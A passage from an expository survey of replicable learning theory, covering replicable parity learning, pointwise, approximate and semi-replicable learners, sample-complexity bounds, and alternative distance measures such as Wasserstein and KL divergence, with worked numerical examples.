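4. Use the seed to pick a random threshold, and output the largest subspace whose count reaches it.

Suppose a team's sample is 100, 010, 100, 110, 001, 100, 010. The first pass collects 100, 010 and 001, which generate all vectors of three bits. The second pass collects 100 and 110, and the third collects 100 and 010. Each pair generates the plane of vectors that end in 0. The whole space therefore has a count of 1 and the plane a count of 2. If another team's sample has 110 in place of the rare vector 001, the plane's count is 3 and the whole space's count is 0. With a threshold of 1.5, both teams output the plane.

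The counts are stable because changing one record changes each count by at most 1 and all the counts together by at most 2. Noivirt and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − η, every subspace's counts in two independent samples of size n differ by at most 3√(n·ln(1/η)). The subspaces from one sample are nested, so there are at most d per sample and 2d in total. The teams can disagree only if the threshold falls between the two counts of one of these subspaces, which is unlikely if the range of thresholds is wide enough. With enough data, this range is still small compared with n/d², so the subspaces that miss the threshold account for few examples.

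To learn a parity, each team adds the label to each example as an extra bit and finds a subspace in this way. If the subspace contains the vector whose only 1 is the label bit, no parity fits the examples in it, and the team reports failure. Otherwise, the team uses the seed to pick a random parity from all those that fit these examples. Two teams with the same subspace choose from the same parities, even though their examples differ, so they pick the same one.

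Before this result, every class that Noivirt and colleagues knew to have an efficient replicable learner for all populations also had an efficient SQ learner. Parities have an efficient purely private learner, so they had also been a natural candidate for a class with an efficient private learner but no efficient replicable one.

The learner is efficient in theory but needs a great deal of data. To find a subspace that contains all but a fraction α of the examples, the proof uses a sample of size 144·d⁶·ln(2/ρ)/(ρ²α²), which is about 280 trillion when d = 20 and ρ = α = 0.1. The random-threshold learner for finite classes would be much faster in this case, even though it tests every parity, because there are only about a million parities on 20 bits.

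Noivirt and colleagues also tested the new learner on 20-bit inputs, with at most 1,000 examples and a much smaller range of thresholds than the proof requires. Gaussian elimination was almost perfectly accurate, but two runs gave the same parity only 20% to 30% of the time. With the larger samples, two runs of the new learner gave the same parity about 90% of the time, short of the intended 95%. Its accuracy with 1,000 examples was about 88%.

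All of this assumes that the labels contain no errors. Researchers conjecture that no efficient algorithm can learn parities when a constant fraction of the labels are wrong at random. SQ algorithms can usually tolerate such errors because they rely only on averages.

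## Weaker requirements for problems with no replicable algorithm

Thresholds on the real line have infinite Littlestone dimension, so no replicable algorithm can learn them, however much data and computing time it uses. Yet an ordinary learner needs only 59 examples to find a threshold with an error of at most 5%. In *Approximate Replicability in Learning*, Max Hopkins, Russell Impagliazzo and Christopher Ye study three weaker requirements for such cases. Pointwise replicability requires two teams' classifiers to agree on any one fixed input. Approximate replicability requires them to agree on most of the population. Semi-replicability still requires identical classifiers, but lets the teams share some unlabelled data. As Noivirt and colleagues point out, the amount of data needed under all three depends on the VC dimension, not the Littlestone dimension.

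### Agreement on one input

An algorithm is ρ-pointwise replicable if, for every D and every input x,

Pr[A(S; r)(x) ≠ A(S'; r)(x)] ≤ ρ,

where A(S; r)(x) is the label that the learned classifier gives to x. Suppose a bank trains a classifier to approve or refuse loans. With ρ = 0.01, a second classifier, trained on fresh data with the same seed, would make the same decision about any particular applicant at least 99% of the time. But the two classifiers could still disagree about 10 of every 1,000 applicants, so they might almost never be identical.

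Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye turn any ordinary learner into a pointwise replicable one, starting from three steps:

1. Train the learner on T separate samples.
2. For each input x, compute p̂(x), the share of the T classifiers that assign 1 to x.
3. Use the seed to draw a separate random cutoff between 0 and 1 for each input, and assign 1 to x if p̂(x) is at least its cutoff.

Two teams disagree about x only if the cutoff for x falls between their values of p̂(x). These values differ by at most 1/√(2T) on average, so T = 200 classifiers are enough for ρ = 0.05.

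On average, the new classifier is as accurate as the T classifiers behind it, but an unlucky set of cutoffs can make it much worse. An anonymous reviewer found a counterexample to an earlier version of the proof. Two inputs are equally common and always have label 1. The class contains only two classifiers, and each wrongly assigns 0 to a different input, so both have an error of 50%. If the learner picks each about half the time, p̂ is about ½ for both inputs. With probability about ¼, both inputs then get the label 0, and the new classifier is always wrong.

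The corrected algorithm treats common inputs separately. Each appears many times in the sample, so the team can choose its label with a replicable test of which label is more frequent. The cutoffs decide only the labels of rare inputs, where good luck on some inputs largely cancels bad luck on others.

Up to logarithmic factors, this takes d/(ρ²α²) + 1/(ρ²α⁴) examples in the agnostic setting, where d is the VC dimension and α the permitted excess error. The second term comes from labelling the common inputs, and for α = 0.05 it is the larger one whenever d is below 400. Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye asked whether it was necessary. Zhang (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning*, proved that it is not. For finite or countable domains, the best possible number of examples is, up to a constant factor,

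d/(ρ²α²) + log(1/β)/α²,

where β is the failure probability. With d = 10, α = ρ = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹, and leaving out constants, the terms are 1.6 million and about 8,300.

Zhang's method replaces the independent cutoffs with a rotation. The seed gives every input a random position on a circle, and all the positions turn together. Input x has label 1 for a share p̂(x) of each full turn, so the error averaged over a turn equals the average error of the T classifiers, even if a few inputs are very common. In the example with two inputs, both have label 0 at some moments only if both have label 1 at others. The algorithm measures on fresh data how much better than average the classifier is at each moment, and keeps a running total as the circle turns. It then uses the seed to pick a moment when the total is reaching a new high. Because the total is still rising then, the error can't be much above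 average. Inputs whose labels clearly favour 0 or 1 need a further correction.

The term d/(ρ²α²) is unavoidable for any accurate pointwise replicable learner. Suppose the class can label d equally common inputs in every possible way, and each input's labels are determined by its own slightly biased coin. The learner can then replicably determine which way any one of these coins is biased, which takes about 1/(ρ²α²) tosses. Only one in d examples is a toss of that coin, so the learner needs about d times as many examples.

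### Agreement on most inputs

If a learner is ρ-pointwise replicable, two teams' classifiers disagree on at most a fraction ρ of the population on average. By Markov's inequality, they disagree on more than a fraction γ with probability at most ρ/γ. With ρ = 0.001, for example, they disagree on more than 1% of the population at most 10% of the time.

An algorithm is (ρ, γ)-approximately replicable if, for every distribution D, with probability at least 1 − ρ, two teams that share a seed get classifiers that disagree on at most a fraction γ of the population.

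The learner again uses random cutoffs, but it needs only about 1/γ² classifiers, because disagreements about many rare inputs add up to a fairly predictable total. The teams must also agree simultaneously on all inputs that each make up more than γ of the population, because disagreement about even one of them would break the guarantee.

### Exact agreement with shared unlabelled data

Labels are often expensive, while unlabelled images or texts are plentiful and easy for research groups to share. In the semi-replicable model, both teams have the same unlabelled sample U as well as the same seed. Each then draws its own labelled sample, and the two classifiers must be identical with probability at least 1 − ρ. The algorithm has two stages:

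1. Write down every way the class could label U, and run an ordinary learner on each labelling. Both teams get the same finite list of classifiers.
2. Use the labelled data to choose from this list with the replicable learner for finite classes.

About d/α shared examples are enough for the list to contain a good classifier. The list then has at most (d/α)^d members, up to a constant factor in the exponent. The replicable learner's sample size grows with the square of the logarithm of this number, and so with d².

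The table gives the bounds for agnostic learning with a fixed failure probability, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The bounds for pointwise replicability apply to countable domains.

| Requirement | Examples that are enough | Examples that every learner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | d/(ρ²α²) | d/(ρ²α²) |
| Approximate | d/(γ²α²) + 1/(γ²α⁴) + 1/(ρ²γ²α²) + 1/(ρ²γ³) | d/((ρ + γ)²α²) |
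| Semi-replicable, labelled | d²/(ρ²α²) | d²/(ρ²α²) |
| Semi-replicable, shared | d/α | d/α for some classes |

The upper and lower bounds for approximate replicability are far apart when γ is much smaller than ρ, and *Approximate Replicability in Learning* leaves that case open. Semi-replicable learning of any class with infinite Littlestone dimension needs at least about 1/α shared examples, even if they are labeled.

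Shared data help because they give both teams the same information about the input distribution. In his work on strict replicability, Zhang measures how much such information can reduce the number of examples needed when a perfect classifier exists. If the learner knows nothing about the input distribution, the hardest classes of M classifiers need on the order of log²M/(αρ²) examples, apart from a term for the failure probability. This settles the question about finite classes that Larsen and colleagues left open. If the designer knows the distribution exactly, about (log M)^(3/2)/(αρ) examples are enough. For a million classifiers and ρ = 0.01, this is about 370 times fewer examples, ignoring constants.

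### What two teams would report for a threshold

Suppose ages in a population are spread evenly between 18 and 78, and two teams look for a threshold whose error is within α = 0.05 of the best. Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye give an approximately replicable learner for this problem:

1. Sort the ages in the sample and take about 3/α = 60 evenly spaced quantiles as candidate thresholds.
2. Compute each candidate's error rate on the sample.
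3. Choose a position in the list with the exponential mechanism, which favours low error rates, and use correlated sampling so that both teams usually choose the same position.

Ages at the same position in the two teams' lists are nearly equal. Suppose both teams choose the 24th candidate, which is the 40th percentile and lies near age 42. With 160,000 examples each, their estimates of this percentile differ by about four weeks on average. One team might report a threshold of 41.97 years and the other 42.05. They would then disagree only about people between those ages, roughly 0.13% of the population.

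Most of the examples are needed for the teams to choose the same position. This requires estimating error rates to within about ρα, which takes about 1/(ρ²α²) examples. Locating the quantiles precisely enough takes about 1/γ² more. For ρ = α = γ = 0.05, these come to 160,000 and 400, but the full bound also has logarithmic factors, which are large here. With probability up to ρ, the teams may choose different positions, and their thresholds can then be years apart if both are about equally accurate.

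Approximate replicability also does not count disagreement on inputs that are missing from the population. If nobody in the population is aged between 40 and 60, two classifiers with age thresholds of 41 and 59 count as agreeing completely. If they were later used on a population with 50-year-olds, they would give those people opposite labels.

Pointwise replicability covers those missing ages. For thresholds on a countable set, such as ages in whole days, Zhang gives a learner that needs about (1/ρ² + log(1/β))/α² examples. The learner finds many thresholds on separate samples, discards the inaccurate ones, and uses the seed to pick a percentile of the rest. Two teams disagree about 50-year-olds only if that percentile falls between the share of one team's remaining thresholds that are below 50 and the same share for the other team.

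If the teams share unlabelled data, they can report exactly the same threshold. For example, a threshold can label 200 shared ages in only 201 ways, so both teams choose from the same 201 thresholds.

### All three still need a shared seed

None of these relaxations removes the need for shared randomness in agnostic classification. Suppose the population is a single input whose label is determined each time by tossing a possibly biased coin. By the same continuity argument as for estimating a coin's bias, there is some bias at which two teams without a shared seed disagree half the time. They disagree about a fixed input, which rules out pointwise replicability, and that input is the whole population, which rules out approximate replicability. Shared unlabelled data don't help, because they are copies of the same input.

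Spreading the population over more inputs doesn't remove the problem. Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye consider two equally common inputs, each labelled by its own coin, and require only that the teams agree about at least one of them 99% of the time. They use the Poincaré–Miranda theorem to show that, for some pair of coin biases, a learner without a shared seed must produce each of two opposite classifiers with probability at least 10%. Two teams then disagree about both inputs at least 2% of the time, which is more than the 1% allowed.

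### Other distances between output distributions

Instead of relaxing what counts as agreement between two outputs, one can change how to compare output distributions. Kalavasis and colleagues define TV-indistinguishability as one case of a general property. An algorithm is ρ-indistinguishable with respect to d if, for every D,

E[d(A(S), A(S'))] ≤ ρ,

where d can be any of a large family of measures of dissimilarity (here d is not the VC dimension). One alternative to TV distance is the Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how far apart the answers are. Where TV distance is the smallest probability of disagreement that any coupling can reach, Wasserstein distance is the smallest average difference between the two answers.

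If one team always reports 0.500 and the other always reports 0.501, the TV distance is 1, the maximum, but the Wasserstein distance is only 0.001.

For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the expected Wasserstein distance is 0.0056 whether a team reports the raw share of heads, adds random noise of width 0.1, or rounds to a random grid of width 0.1. The expected TV distance is 0.994 for the raw share and 0.056 for the other two methods. Noise and rounding therefore do not reduce the Wasserstein distance, and they make the answer less accurate.

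The Wasserstein distance also doesn't measure how often outputs match. When two teams share a seed, their answers differ by 0.0056 on average whether they add noise or round to a grid. The rounded answers usually match, but the noisy ones almost never do. If the teams add noise using separate seeds, their answers differ by about 0.033 on average, although their output distributions are as close as before.

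KL divergence is stricter than TV distance. It is infinite if one team can get an output that is impossible for the other, which happens with the random grid whenever the two shares of heads differ. Gaussian noise keeps it finite, and with a standard deviation of 0.03, the expected KL divergence for the coin is about 0.028.

### When accuracy is enough

When two teams estimate a mean, accuracy implies approximate agreement. If each team's estimate is within α of the truth with probability at least 1 − β, the two estimates are within 2α of each other with probability at least 1 − 2β, with or without a shared seed. In the cycling survey, with 2,050 respondents, each team's estimate is within three percentage points of the true share at least 95% of the time, so the two estimates are within six points of each other at least 90% of the time. If the true share is 30%, they are within three points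 of each other about 96% of the time.

This argument requires all good answers to be close together. If a perfect classifier exists, they are, because two classifiers with errors of at most α can disagree on at most 2α of the population. But if labels are fair coin tosses, the classifier that always answers 0 and the one that always answers 1 are equally accurate and disagree about everyone. Approximate replicability has to hold on populations without a perfect classifier too, so Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye's algorithm first compares the lowest error rate on the sample with a random cutoff that both teams share. If the error rate is above the cutoff, the algorithm outputs a fixed classifier.

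Accurate estimates can also lead to very different decisions. *Replicability in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies agents that estimate the long-run reward of each action in each state and use the estimates to choose an action. If two actions are worth 0.500 and 0.501, a tiny error can make an agent that always picks the highest estimate switch from one to the other. The paper instead has the agent choose at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ·estimated reward). With λ = 7, swapping the two estimates changes the probability of choosing the first action only from 49.8% to 50.2%.

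The paper's definition of approximate replicability can use any measure of distance between outputs, and each team has its own random seed. With N state-action pairs, estimating rewards accurately takes a number of samples proportional to N, while the paper's efficient method for getting identical estimates needs a number proportional to N³.

### Choosing between exact and close agreement

An auditor can check that a company trained its classifier as it says it did by running the same procedure on fresh data with the company's seed and comparing the results. If the procedure is replicable, an honest company fails this test with probability at most ρ, averaged over seeds, and any change to the classifier causes a mismatch. If the auditor instead accepts classifiers that disagree on up to 1% of the population, a company could reverse its decisions about everyone in a small town and still pass.

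Exact agreement also persists when both teams process their outputs in the same way, but close agreement may not. If a clinic treats patients with a risk score above 0.5, scores of 0.4999 and 0.5001 lead to different treatment. This kind of processing can't increase the TV distance, but it can increase the Wasserstein distance.

Scientists who estimate a quantity usually need only close answers, and requiring identical ones can waste data. With a random grid of width 0.1, two teams need about 318,000 tosses each of a fair coin to get identical answers at ρ = 0.01. The raw share of heads in 1,000 tosses is more accurate than the grid answer, with a standard error of 0.016, and two teams' shares differ by 0.018 on average. But the teams should agree on a tolerance before they see the results, since otherwise they could call almost any two estimates close.
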